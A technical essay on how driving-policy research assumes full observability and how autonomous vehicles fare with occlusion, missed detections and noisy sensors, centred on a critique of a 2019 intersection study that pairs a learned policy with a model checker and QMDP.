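# Full observability in traffic models and how autonomous vehicles fare when sensors miss or misjudge nearby vehicles

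## What a traffic model assumes the vehicle can see

An autonomous vehicle's driving policy is the rule that decides, several times a second, whether to brake, accelerate, steer or continue unchanged. On a road, the policy relies on a list of nearby road users with estimated positions and speeds. Perception software produces this list from the measurements of cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses). The list can omit a vehicle, give the wrong position or motion for it, or reach the policy late.

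Researchers mostly develop driving policies in simulators, which hold the exact position and speed of every vehicle in memory. Copying those numbers into the policy's input takes almost no work. Full observability is the assumption that the policy receives the true state of the traffic, with nothing missing, wrong or late. In practice, studies make this assumption to different degrees, and the label "fully observable" is a poor guide to how much information a study's designers gave the policy.

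### A lane change as a Markov decision process

The standard model of a driving problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which decisions are made in sequence and each one affects the situation in which the next is made. *Reinforcement Learning with Iterative Reasoning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2020) simulates a lane change in a traffic jam. A broken-down car blocks the lane of the ego vehicle, the automated vehicle whose decisions are under study. The ego vehicle has to merge into the neighbouring lane, where the gaps between cars are around 2 m.

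An MDP has five parts, $(S, A, T, R, \gamma)$. A state $s$ describes the traffic at one moment, and $S$ is the set of all possible states. The set $A$ holds the actions. Here there are six, each combining a target speed (0, 3 or 5 m/s) with either staying in lane or changing, and the policy picks one every half second. The transition model $T(s,a,s')$ gives the probability that action $a$ takes the traffic from state $s$ to state $s'$, so it contains everything the model assumes about how other drivers respond. The reward $R(s,a)$ scores each step. Bouton and colleagues deduct 1 for a collision, add 1 for passing the blocked car, add 0.01 for being in the target lane and deduct a little for straying from the desired speed. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and the aim is to maximise the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma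 = 0.95$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 60% of its full value.

Solving the problem means finding $Q^*(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

The best policy takes the action with the largest $Q^*$. The equation uses the true state throughout, and no term represents uncertainty about where the other cars are.

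The word "Markov" refers to a condition on the state. The next state may depend on the present state and action, but not on how the traffic got there:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \ldots) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

Whether this holds depends on what the modeller includes in $s$. Positions alone are not enough, since a car at a given spot may be moving at any speed, so $s$ must include speeds too. In *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States*, Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2020) had to include each car's sideways speed for a similar reason. In their freeway simulator, a driver who has begun a lane change always finishes it, and positions alone would not show which way a car between two lanes is going.

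A typical state vector comes from Lee, Eom and Kwon (2024), in *AD4RL*, a collection of datasets and benchmarks for learning to drive from recorded data:

$$s = [v_1, p_1, k_1, v_2, p_2, k_2, \ldots, v_N, p_N, k_N]^\top$$

Here $v_n$ is the speed of vehicle $n$, $p_n$ is its position along the road and $k_n$ is its lane number. The stretch of US Highway 101 in the data carried about 117 vehicles at a time, so describing them all takes about 351 numbers.

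### Four different inputs

Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, define a driving policy as a mapping from "states, i.e., observations of a traffic environment" to actions. The "i.e." is harmless where the policy sees everything, but it passes over a choice. What reaches the policy can be any of the following:

1. the true state of all traffic, including vehicles that are far away or behind a building;
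2. perfect data on the vehicles within some range, and nothing about the rest;
3. noisy data on the vehicles within range;
4. raw sensor input, such as camera images, from which the policy must work out for itself what is there.

Few learned policies receive the true state of all traffic. Lee and colleagues write out the full state vector but let their policy see only the closest vehicle ahead and behind in each visible lane. Full observability is better suited to benchmarks. In *Deep Reinforcement-Learning-Based Driving Policy for Autonomous Road Vehicles*, Makantasis, Kontorinaki and Nikolos (2019) compared their learned policy with an optimal one from dynamic programming. Dynamic programming requires the behaviour of the whole system in advance, so for that comparison they made every other car hold a constant speed. Radio can physically justify access to other cars' states, but only for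 cars that carry a working transmitter. In one experiment in *AutoDRIVE* (2022), a platform for simulated and small-scale driving research, the other vehicles at an intersection transmit their states to the ego vehicle.

Perfect data within a limited range is far more common. Bouton and colleagues' policy receives exact relative positions and speeds for up to eight cars within 30 m. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), the radius is 50 m. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, gave their policies the closest 63 objects within 100 m. Makantasis and colleagues justify the exact data by assuming that a fusion module combines and cross-checks the on-board sensors well enough to make the positions and speeds accurate. *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defends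 the cut-off on the grounds that distant vehicles are harder to observe and may not help the decision much. That is plausible for a car 300 m back, but a distance limit alone still leaves in the input a car 15 m away that is hidden behind a parked van.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) gives its simulated driver near-exact knowledge of its own motion but adds Gaussian noise to the driver's data on surrounding traffic within range. The spread of the noise depends on distance. The noise alters entries in the list of surrounding vehicles, but noise on a car's position cannot by itself remove the car from the list.

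Policies that use raw sensor input don't receive a list of nearby vehicles. The policy in *PerlAD* (2026) receives images from cameras around the car, and the policy in *Dreamer-SAC* (2026) receives a front camera image plus 125 numbers that include lidar readings and the car's own state. Image input can still be unrealistic. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) trained policies on images of a world in which vehicles are plain boxes and traffic lights are small spheres. One box can hide another in these images, but they don't show rain, glare or a person in a dark coat at night.

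### Perfect measurements and hidden intentions

Knowing other cars' exact positions and speeds does not give a vehicle full observability if drivers differ in temperament. The work of Bouton and colleagues "assumes perfect measurements", but they note that their agent still lacks full observability because it cannot observe other cars' accelerations or the internal states that govern how their drivers behave. Two cars with the same position and speed may behave differently a second later, one yielding and the other closing the gap.

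When researchers call a driving problem partially observable, they often mean only that other drivers' intentions are hidden. In *Dream to Drive with Predictive Individual World Model* (2025), the perception module supplies two seconds of every vehicle's positions and headings, and only the drivers' intentions are unobservable. *Interaction-Aware Behavior Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Validated with Real Traffic Data* (2021) models a lane change with two other cars, one ahead and one behind in the target lane, and adds a single hidden variable to the three cars' physical states. The phrase "partially observable" in an abstract therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a sensor in the study ever fails.

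Hidden intentions measurably worsen a planner's performance even without sensor errors. Sunberg and Kochenderfer's ego vehicle had 1,000 m to cross from the rightmost to the leftmost lane of a four-lane freeway. It knew every car's position and speed exactly, but not the drivers' habits (preferred gap, politeness, willingness to brake). A planner that assumed every driver was normal usually got across but caused many unsafe situations, defined as hard braking or very slow driving by any car because the simulator does not allow crashes. A planner that treated drivers' habits as random and redrawn at each step could be very safe, but its success rate never exceeded 80%. Compared with those two, a planner that kept track of what each driver was probably like typically halved the rate of unsafe situations or raised the success rate by 50%. Sensor errors would add to these difficulties.

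### Observation models and beliefs

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the mathematical tool for incomplete information. *Flow* (2017), a framework for traffic experiments, describes it as the five parts of the MDP plus a set of possible observations and a probability distribution over them. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) writes this distribution, the observation model, as $P(o' \mid s', a)$, the probability of receiving observation $o'$ when the true state is $s'$ after action $a$. Full observability is the special case in which the observation always equals the state.

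In every other case the agent can hold a belief $b$, a probability for each possible true state, and revise it in two steps. The first moves the old belief forward in time through the transition model, which gives a prediction $\bar b$ before the new observation arrives:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

The second corrects the prediction with the observation $o'$, using Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') = \frac{\bar b(s')\, P(o' \mid s', a)}{\sum_{x} \bar b(x)\, P(o' \mid x, a)}$$

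The observation model in the numerator raises the probability of states that would have made the new observation likely and lowers the probability of the others. The denominator sums over every possible state $x$ to give the overall probability of the observation. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

As an invented example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a car occupies the space to the left of the ego vehicle before it changes lanes. The detector reports a car that is there 90% of the time, and reports a phantom in 5% of frames when the space is empty. If one frame shows no car, and the traffic has not moved since the 20% estimate, the probability that the space is occupied falls to $0.2 \times 0.1 / (0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.95)$, or about 2.6%. If a lorry blocks the line of sight, so that the detector could not have reported a real car, the same empty frame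 leaves the probability at about 21%. A policy that assumes full observability receives a list without a car in both cases and acts as though the probability were zero.

The example also shows that a belief is only as accurate as its observation model. Ten empty frames in a row would reduce the estimated probability of a car to almost zero, but only if each frame is an independent chance of detecting it. A detector that misses a car for a lasting reason, such as an odd shape or poor contrast with the road, is likely to miss it again in the next frame.

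Lauri and colleagues note that the belief is a sufficient statistic for the history: it contains everything in the past observations and actions that is useful for choosing actions, in a form that does not grow. A POMDP policy therefore maps beliefs to actions, where an MDP policy maps states to actions. This means an action can be worth taking for the information it reveals. Lauri and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that slows down at a junction without signals to find out what pedestrians and other drivers intend, and gets through sooner as a result. Sunberg and Kochenderfer point out that planners which assume the state is known, or will be after one step (the QMDP approximation), assign no value to learning about it and so never choose an action to gain information. For example, such a planner would treat creeping forward to look past a parked van as a delay with no benefit.

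### How one missing vehicle breaks the Markov property

If the list of vehicles is incomplete, future observations depend on more than the current observation, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) states in general form. The incomplete list therefore can't be treated as an MDP with fewer cars.

Take two vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle in the same lane. The nearer is a van at 25 m/s. The farther is a car 60 m beyond the van, moving at 15 m/s, and the van hides it. To predict what the van will do, use the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for car-following, which Sunberg and Kochenderfer also use:

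$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{g^*}{g}\right)^{2}\right], \qquad g^* = g_0 + Tv + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the van's speed, $g$ its gap to the car in front and $\Delta v$ the speed at which it is closing that gap. The driver's parameters are the desired speed $v_0$, the gap $g_0$ kept in a standing queue, the desired time gap $T$, and the comfortable acceleration $a$ and braking $b$. With Sunberg and Kochenderfer's values for a normal driver and $\delta = 4$, the van speeds up at about 1.0 m/s² with an empty road ahead and brakes at about 4.1 m/s² with the slow car ahead, just past their threshold for hard braking.

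In both cases, the ego vehicle currently observes one van at the same distance, travelling at 25 m/s. If it had a clear view of the slow car three seconds ago, before the van pulled in between them, it could predict the braking from that earlier frame but not from the current one. The observations then violate the Markov property, because the history contains information about the next observation that the current observation lacks. The traffic itself is still Markovian, as long as its description includes the hidden car.

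A policy with memory can use the old frame, but some published policies have no memory. The agents in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* receive only the current time step, as does one of Sisask and colleagues' two networks. This is reasonable when the policy has exact data on everything nearby. When vehicles can drop out of view, however, a car missing from the current input has no effect on the decision. Memory cannot help if the ego vehicle never saw the slow car at all, and the van's braking is then the first evidence that anything is there.

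### The kinds of error

Occlusion occurs when an object blocks a sensor's line of sight to a road user. A simulator can compute it without drawing images. In *Nocturne* (Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2022), each driver has a view 120 degrees wide and 80 m deep, and sees another vehicle if at least one straight ray reaches it without first passing through a road user. The vehicles are flat rectangles, so drivers cannot see over a low car, and Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the model too pessimistic about what drivers can see.

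A missed detection, or false negative, is a road user within the sensor's view that the perception system does not report. The policy's input looks the same as when a road user is occluded, but the two problems need different remedies. A vehicle can often work out from the scene's geometry which areas it cannot see and slow down, but that geometry does not reveal a missed detection. A false positive is the opposite error, in which the system reports something that is not there. *A Closed-Loop Evaluation of Capability Loss and Recovery in Compressed Driving Policies* (2026) uses a small-robot simulator in which a single camera is the robot's only view of its surroundings. Both errors occur in this simulator, and some pedestrians leave the camera's view halfway across the road.

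In a misjudged state, a road user is reported but its position, speed, heading, type or predicted motion is wrong. Observation delay is the time between an event on the road and the moment the policy can act on it. Even if every measurement was correct when the sensor recorded it, a car travelling at 25 m/s moves 12.5 m during a half-second delay.

Deliberate manipulation differs from the other kinds because someone alters the sensor data, or the scene in front of the sensor, to produce an error that suits them. Average error rates are then of little use to an engineer, since an attacker looks for the rare input that does the most harm. Researchers include the attacker in the model, for example in a state-adversarial MDP, where the attacker changes what the policy observes but not the true traffic. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) models the attacker as a second player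 with its own observations, actions and reward. The policy under attack receives data on only the six nearest vehicles.

Even the "true" state is sometimes incomplete. Many simulators replay the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which was recorded by a sensor-equipped car and so lacks the vehicles that car could not see. Vinitsky and colleagues describe vehicles that "unpredictably flicker in and out of existence", and they kept only those present at the start of each scene. Sisask and colleagues tested their policies on scenes from the same dataset, and in 20% of the 56 failures they inspected, a vehicle had appeared in front of or inside the ego vehicle. Gaps in the recording are a likely cause, though they did not trace it.

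### Reasons for the assumption, and the objection to it

The oldest reason for assuming full observability is that planning without it is computationally hard. Solving even a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, so an efficient general method probably does not exist. Exact methods store the value of a belief as a set of linear functions, and each further step of planning can increase the size of the set from $|\Gamma|$ to $|A|\,|\Gamma|^{|\Omega|}$, where $|\Omega|$ is the number of possible observations. With three actions and two observations, 3 functions can become 27 and then 2,187. Lauri and colleagues put the practical limit of exact methods at a few dozen states. This argument is weaker now that approximate planners handle much larger problems, including Sunberg and Kochenderfer's freeway with up to ten cars.

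Simulation speed matters more to current work. Policies that learn by trial and error may need billions of steps, and the simulator *GPUDrive* (2024) reaches a peak of 2.3 million a second, counting each vehicle's step separately. Rowe and colleagues report that simulators that output lists of objects run at hundreds of thousands of steps a second, while their own runs at 50,000 when it draws simplified pictures. They also found that training large networks directly from pictures by trial and error took too much computation, so they first trained a teacher on exact simulator data and then had the picture-based policy copy it. With exact lists, Sisask and colleagues ran one of their networks through 630 years of driving in eight to ten days on a single graphics processor. Simulating occlusion alone need not take so much computation, since Vinitsky and colleagues' line-of-sight test runs at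 over 2,000 steps a second, but that is still slow by these standards.

Researchers also use numerical inputs so that they can study decisions without having to solve image processing. Lee and colleagues observe that when a single network turns images into steering, the source of a failure is hard to find. Separating the two problems is good experimental practice, and exact data is the right place to start for a question such as whether a policy can learn to merge at all.

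A policy that drives well on exact data can be expected to drive well with an accurate detector only if planning errors and perception errors are separable, and there are good reasons to think they are not. Training on exact data does not teach a policy to leave room for errors. In Bouton and colleagues' traffic jam, with gaps around 2 m, an error of 1 m in a neighbour's position uses up half the gap. The policy's actions also affect what the sensors can see next. For example, pulling up close behind a lorry widens the area that the lorry hides. Braking for a vehicle that isn't there puts the vehicle and any traffic behind it in a situation that may be missing from both the policy's training and the detector's test set.

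*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) similarly concludes that, in work using the CARLA simulator, over-idealised sensing will limit the safety of learned policies until noise-aware perception becomes standard. This is a reviewer's judgement rather than a measured result, and researchers who use exact data disagree about the remedy. Bouton and colleagues hold that measurement uncertainty can be handled after training, by combining the finished policy's values with a belief. Sisask and colleagues, who want to run their policies on a real car in Tartu, Estonia, accept a perfect map of one city as realistic but call perfect detection a fundamental limitation. They conclude that training has to include occlusions and detection noise. Handling uncertainty after training takes much less work, but a policy trained on exact data has not learned to gather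 missing information, and adding a belief afterwards does not teach it to.

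## An intersection policy trained on perfect information and tested with faulty sensors

A year before the traffic-jam study, Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments*, trained a policy to cross an intersection with perfect observations, then added a belief and ran it with noisy, incomplete ones. The networks are tiny by current standards, but the paper is still worth studying because it keeps the learned policy, the safety check and the treatment of sensor errors separate, so a reader can tell which parts depend on perfect information.

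The ego vehicle starts at rest at a T-shaped intersection without stop signs and must get past both cars and pedestrians. Its path is fixed, so the policy only picks an acceleration of −4, −2, 0 or 2 m/s², ten times a second. Two years earlier, *Belief State Planning for Autonomously Navigating Urban Intersections* (Bouton, Kochenderfer and Cosgun, 2017) had modeled intersection driving as a full POMDP. The later paper drops this approach because it scales badly to many road users.

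### The model checker and its threshold

Before any learning takes place, a program called a model checker calculates $P_S(s,a)$ for every state and action. This is the probability that the vehicle reaches its goal without a collision if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts as safely as possible:

$$P_S(s,a) = \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} P_S(s',a')$$

The value is 1 once the vehicle reaches the goal and 0 after a collision. This is the earlier MDP value equation with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, 0 otherwise, and no discounting. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the general form of this conversion, in which an expected reward equals a probability of success.

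The calculation needs a finite list of states, so Bouton and colleagues rounded positions to 2 m and speeds to 2 m/s. With the ego vehicle, one other car and one pedestrian, this gives about 23 million states. The calculation also needs a complete model of how the other car and the pedestrian behave. In the simulator, the car follows right-of-way rules, but its acceleration varies somewhat at random. The pedestrian crosses if the time to collision looks long enough.

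The designer then chooses a threshold $\lambda$, the lowest acceptable probability of success. The policy may use only the actions with $P_S(s,a) > \lambda$, and if no action qualifies, it takes the one with the highest $P_S$. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.99, and braking scores 0.999, holding speed 0.995 and accelerating 0.97. The policy may then brake or hold its speed.

Deep Q-learning, which trains a neural network to approximate $Q^*$ by trial and error, is used to choose among the permitted actions. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, with no penalty for collisions because the threshold is supposed to have already removed the dangerous actions. The network's twelve inputs are the exact position, speed and heading of the ego vehicle, the car and the pedestrian. Both the safety probabilities and the learned values are therefore functions of the true state.

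### Five networks that estimate what the sensors miss

The sensors in the tests have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 m in position and 0.5 m/s in speed. They miss a visible road user 10% of the time, or about once a second at ten updates a second, and report a phantom 10% of the time when nobody is visible. They never detect anyone behind an obstacle. The simulator checks for obstacles by drawing a straight line from the front of the ego vehicle to the road user.

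Five recurrent neural networks turn these observations into a belief. A recurrent network carries an internal summary from one time step to the next, so it can keep track of a car that has gone behind a building. Each network receives the observed state of the ego vehicle, the car, the pedestrian and an obstacle, then estimates the true state of the car and the pedestrian and the probability that each is present. Bouton and colleagues trained each network on a different portion of 3,000 simulated 40-second runs, which total about 33 hours of traffic. The networks' predictions therefore differ where the observations are ambiguous, and the five predictions together serve as the belief.

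In one published example, the ego vehicle stays at the stop line while an obstacle hides part of the road. The five predictions spread out, and the estimated probability of a hidden car rises the longer the area stays hidden, because new cars enter the simulation at a constant rate. When a car emerges, the predictions converge on it.

Bouton and colleagues concede that a particle filter could have done this job, since they knew the simulator's rules. A particle filter is a standard tracking method that represents the belief as many guessed states, each weighted by how well it fits the observations. The researchers wanted a method that could learn things that are hard to write down, such as how often cars emerge from a particular side street or how sharply a driver brakes for a pedestrian. They left a comparison with standard trackers to later work.

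The test was easier than real driving in several respects. The networks were trained on data from the same simulator used in the tests, so they had learned the correct rate of new arrivals. That rate would be too low at a busier junction. Every detection also carried a correct identity throughout the run, so the networks never had to work out whether a car coming out from behind a building was the one that had gone behind it, which is a large part of real tracking. The missed detections were probably easy to fill in as well. If each miss is independent, as the description suggests, a visible car goes unreported for a full second once in ten billion times, and remembering a few frames is enough. The study did not include a detector that keeps missing the same car.

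### Splitting busy scenes into small ones

The model checker and the policy can handle one car and one pedestrian. For a busier street, Bouton and colleagues form every combination of one car, one pedestrian and one obstacle, and evaluate each as a small scene of its own. They also add a car and a pedestrian marked "absent", so that the vehicle always allows for someone coming out of a hidden area. Three cars, two pedestrians and one building make 4 × 3 × 1 = 12 scenes. Each action then gets the score from its worst scene:

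$$P_S(b,a) = \min_i P_S(b_i,a), \qquad Q(b,a) = \min_i Q(b_i,a)$$

A distant car produces high scores for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice. The computation grows in proportion to the number of cars. With one pedestrian present, the program could handle up to seven cars while making a decision every tenth of a second.

An earlier paper from the group, *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (Bouton, Julian and colleagues, 2018), combines scores computed for one pedestrian at a time and notes that such combinations are not guaranteed to be optimal. Putting a car and a pedestrian in the same small scene is an improvement because the policy can then take advantage of a car that is stopping for the pedestrian.

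Bouton and colleagues worry that taking the minimum may be too cautious in a crowd. But it can also overstate the probability of safety, because a threshold met in each small scene may not be met for the whole street. If ten cars each leave a 99% chance of getting through, and the risks are independent, the minimum is 99% but the chance of avoiding all ten is about 90%.

### The five scenarios

Bouton and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations and recorded the time to the goal and the number of collisions. Three of the five scenarios involve faulty sensors.

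| Scenario | Traffic | Sensors | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | One car from the left or right, at up to 8 m/s | Noise, misses and phantoms | Similar times for all policies; fewer collisions with the belief updater |
| b | As in a, but an obstacle always hides the car at the start | As in a, plus occlusion | Fewer collisions with the belief updater |
| c | One car that yields to one pedestrian | Perfect | Learned policy without the model checker is fastest and collides most |
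| d | One car turning left that should yield once the ego vehicle moves | Perfect | As in c |
| e | A steady flow of cars and pedestrians, with obstacles | As in b | Learned policies take about half as long as rule-based ones |

They compared five policies. Three used the same hand-written rules, one on the raw detections, one with the belief updater, and one with the model checker. The other two were learned policies, one trained without the model checker and the other the complete system.

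The rule-based policy pulls out when the time to collision exceeds a limit, assuming the other car accelerates as hard as it can. By design, it never crashes when its observations are perfect, so sensor errors must have caused its collisions in scenario a. It had more collisions with raw detections than with the belief updater, probably because a stopped car that makes a new decision every tenth of a second can pull out after a single frame in which the other car is missing.

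Bouton and colleagues compared driving with and without the updater only for the rule-based policy, so their evidence that a belief repairs the damage from faulty detections comes from a policy that wasn't trained. Because the learned policy always used the updater, the study doesn't measure how badly a policy trained on perfect information drives when it receives raw, faulty detections directly.

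The learned policy without the model checker collided more often than the rule-based policy in scenario a, even with the updater, and it had the most collisions in scenarios c and d, where its sensors were perfect. Its reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. If the discount factor were 0.99 per step, a one-second delay would reduce the goal's value by about 10%, and the policy could increase its expected reward by accepting a crash risk of up to nearly 5% to save that second, however good its sensors were.

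Neither policy that ran behind the model checker had a collision in the 10,000 simulations. This is the only collision count that Bouton and colleagues give in the text, and the other averages appear as bars in a chart. In scenario e, the complete system was about as fast as the unrestricted learned policy and much safer. Zero in 10,000 is a good result, but it is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a car crossing ten such junctions a day would have roughly one collision a year. The model checker also had the simulator's rules for how other road users behave, which it would not have on a street.

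### QMDP, and why it places no value on looking

The learned values need a true state, and at test time the vehicle has only a belief. Bouton and colleagues bridge the gap with QMDP, an approximation they take from Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The exact value of an action under a belief $b$ is

$$Q(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o'} P(o' \mid b,a) \max_{a'} Q(b',a')$$

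where $b'$ is the belief after observation $o'$. The vehicle has to choose one action $a'$ for the whole of $b'$, because it can't tell which of the possible states it is in. QMDP assumes that from the next step onwards it can tell, and replaces the last term accordingly:

$$\max_{a'} Q(b',a') \;\longrightarrow\; \sum_{s'} b'(s') \max_{a'} Q_{\text{MDP}}(s',a')$$

Here $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ is the solution for a vehicle that sees everything. The maximum is now inside the sum, so each possible state gets its own best action. The next step uses a fact about beliefs. If one averages the updated belief over all the observations that might arrive, the result is the prediction made before observing anything:

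$$\sum_{o'} P(o' \mid b,a)\, b'(s') = \sum_s T(s,a,s')\, b(s)$$

Substituting this removes every trace of the observation model:

$$Q_{\text{QMDP}}(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \max_{a'} Q_{\text{MDP}}(s',a')\Big] = \sum_s b(s)\, Q_{\text{MDP}}(s,a)$$

QMDP values each action by averaging its fully observable values, weighted by the belief. This is quick to compute and properly accounts for risk in the current decision. But it gives the same value to two actions that differ only in what they would reveal. It also never underestimates an action's value, because choosing the best action separately for each state is at least as good as choosing one for all of them.

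In an invented example, a parked lorry blocks the ego vehicle's view of the road it is about to enter, and there is a 5% chance that the lorry hides an approaching car.

| Action | Value if the road is empty | Value if a car is hidden | Average at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −1000 | −40.5 |
| Wait | 9 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Creep forward | 8.5 | 4.5 | 8.3 |

Going is worth $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-1000) = -40.5$. Waiting is worth 9 if the road is clear and 5 if a car is coming, because QMDP assumes the vehicle will know which is true at the next step. It would then either drive off after a short delay or let the car pass first. Creeping forward is worth 0.5 less than waiting in both cases.

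QMDP therefore waits. If the view is still blocked at the next step, the belief has hardly changed, so the three averages come out the same and it waits again. Going becomes the best action only if the probability of a hidden car drops below about 0.1%. Creeping is never the best action, because it is always 0.5 behind. In the published example with the five networks, the probability of a hidden car rises while the vehicle waits, so waiting can make the situation worse.

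The value of 8.8 assumes that the vehicle waits and then learns what is behind the lorry. A vehicle that waits for ever never learns this, so its actual return is zero if waiting earns nothing in itself. If one step of creeping is enough to see past the lorry, the vehicle can achieve the 8.3, and a planner that kept the observation model in its calculation would creep.

### Does the information come by itself?

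Bouton and colleagues knew about this weakness, but they argue that information gathering need not be rewarded at an intersection because it "will occur naturally as the agent moves towards the goal".

This argument is partly right. The example assumes that creeping is worth less than waiting, but their reward can make it worth more. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal, discounted over time, so a metre of safe progress brings it closer. If creeping were worth 0.2 more than waiting instead of 0.5 less, QMDP would creep, at 9.0 against 8.8, and would see past the lorry as a by-product. The argument holds where the route to the goal also leads to a better view and the first few metres carry no risk. It fails where getting a better view means giving up progress or taking a risk. A driver may have to move sideways in the lane to see round a lorry, or slow down well before a blind crosswalk.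 Creeping may also put the front of the car into the path of anything approaching, and the model checker may then forbid it, leaving the vehicle waiting.

The experiments offer only weak support for the reply. In scenario b, an obstacle hides the other car at the start, and the complete system still crossed without collisions in a time comparable to the other policies. But the hidden car is driving towards the junction, so it will come into view even if the ego vehicle stays still. A better test would use a junction where the view opens only if the ego vehicle moves, preferably with some penalty for moving, and would include a planner that accounts for the value of information. The study has neither, so it is unknown how much QMDP loses in these scenes by ignoring that value.

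In an earlier paper, from 2018, Bouton and colleagues studied a crosswalk where an obstacle hides pedestrians, and they state that the vehicle must trade off gathering information against reaching its goal. They trained the policy with the occlusion in place and gave it its last four observations. The policy received the same "absent" value for a hidden pedestrian as for no pedestrian. A policy trained this way can at least learn that slowing down to look helps. The 2019 policy could not learn this because nothing was hidden during its training.

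Results from freeway driving suggest when the approximation does little harm. In Sunberg and Kochenderfer's lane-change experiments, a planner that reasoned about future observations outperformed QMDP in some conditions and only matched it in others. The hidden quantity was each driver's habits, which a vehicle can learn about in ordinary traffic by observing how the driver behaves from one second to the next. However, it cannot observe a car hidden behind a building until one of them moves.

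### A safety probability for a vehicle that sees everything

QMDP's optimism also affects the safety threshold. Suppose the ego vehicle can edge into the junction and still has room to brake one step later. It can then stay safe by braking if a car is coming, or by driving on and clearing the junction if the road is empty. The chance of success computed on the true state is close to 1 in both cases, so the average over any belief is also close to 1, and the action passes the threshold. But if the view is still blocked one step later, the vehicle must choose between braking and driving on without information about whether a car is coming, so its real chance of success is lower.

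The guarantee of Bouton and colleagues therefore holds under full observability. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer say that QMDP can give only an upper bound on the probability of success, whereas a safety case needs a lower bound. Their 2020 method computes both bounds on the belief itself. Its solver explores only the beliefs the agent can reach and narrows the gap between the bounds until it is small enough. They checked the result by simulating 10,000 episodes in a small grid world, and the success rate settled near the lower bound, at around 0.90.

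The method is far from able to handle an intersection. In one of its test problems, a drone must cross a grid without being detected by an agent on the ground, which it can see only at close range, much as a car must keep track of another car hidden behind a building. On a 5 × 5 grid, the solver took about a minute and a half to show that the drone could succeed with a probability of at least 0.96. On a 7 × 7 grid, with 2,402 states, it ran for three and a half hours and hit its memory limit before reaching the intended precision. The intersection model has nearly 10,000 times as many states as that grid. Size alone does not explain the difficulty, because a rover problem with 12,545 states took less than 90 seconds. Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer attribute the difficulty of the drone problem to the many places the unseen agent might be. In the thesis *Safe and scalable planning under uncertainty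 for autonomous driving*, Bouton (2020) presents these guarantees under partial observability as a new contribution, separate from the work on constraining learned policies.

### Later policies that plan with uncertainty

Kamran (2024), in *Generalized Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving under Uncertainty*, also trains policies for occluded intersections, but on noisy observations. The policy learns a distribution of possible returns for each action instead of a single average, so an engineer can adjust how much risk it takes. The safety check uses worst-case assumptions instead of a probability computed on the true state. It allows an action only if the vehicle could still make an emergency manoeuvre afterwards, either stopping before the conflict zone or leaving it in time. Planners built on reachable sets use similar reasoning to account for every position a hidden road user could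 occupy.

Kamran tested these policies at higher noise levels than in training, whereas the 2019 tests used a noise level that the belief networks had been trained on. He reports that the safety layer kept the policy safe at the higher levels and that average driving time was up to 50% shorter than with an ordinary deep Q-network. The safety layer intervened up to 83% less often than with a rule-based policy, but driving times were slightly longer. These tests were in simulation, and the safety claim holds only if the worst-case assumptions do.

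QMDP is still used, mainly because it is fast. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) draws 64 possible futures for the surrounding traffic from a trajectory predictor and chooses among nine manoeuvres, each combining a path with a small sideways shift. Since QMDP treats the futures as independent after the first action, an ordinary processor can search them in parallel and produce a plan in 14 ms, compared with 259 ms for HyP-DESPOT, a fuller POMDP planner. Both were tested on nuPlan, a benchmark based on recorded traffic. In the 272 hardest scenes, with the other vehicles replaying their recorded motion, the QMDP planner scored 82.84 out of 100 and HyP-DESPOT scored 81.82. The QMDP planner also scored higher for avoiding at-fault collisions, 96.76 against 96.32, but slightly lower for staying within the drivable area.

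Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that QMDP is no less safe than full POMDP planning. The comparison can't settle that, because their planner also builds about 150 times as much of its search tree per millisecond, and the extra search may be making up for a worse approximation. The benchmark also supplies the positions and speeds of surrounding road users, so the only uncertainty is where they will go next. As on the freeway, the vehicle finds that out by waiting. The result is therefore little evidence of how the planner would handle a car hidden behind a lorry.

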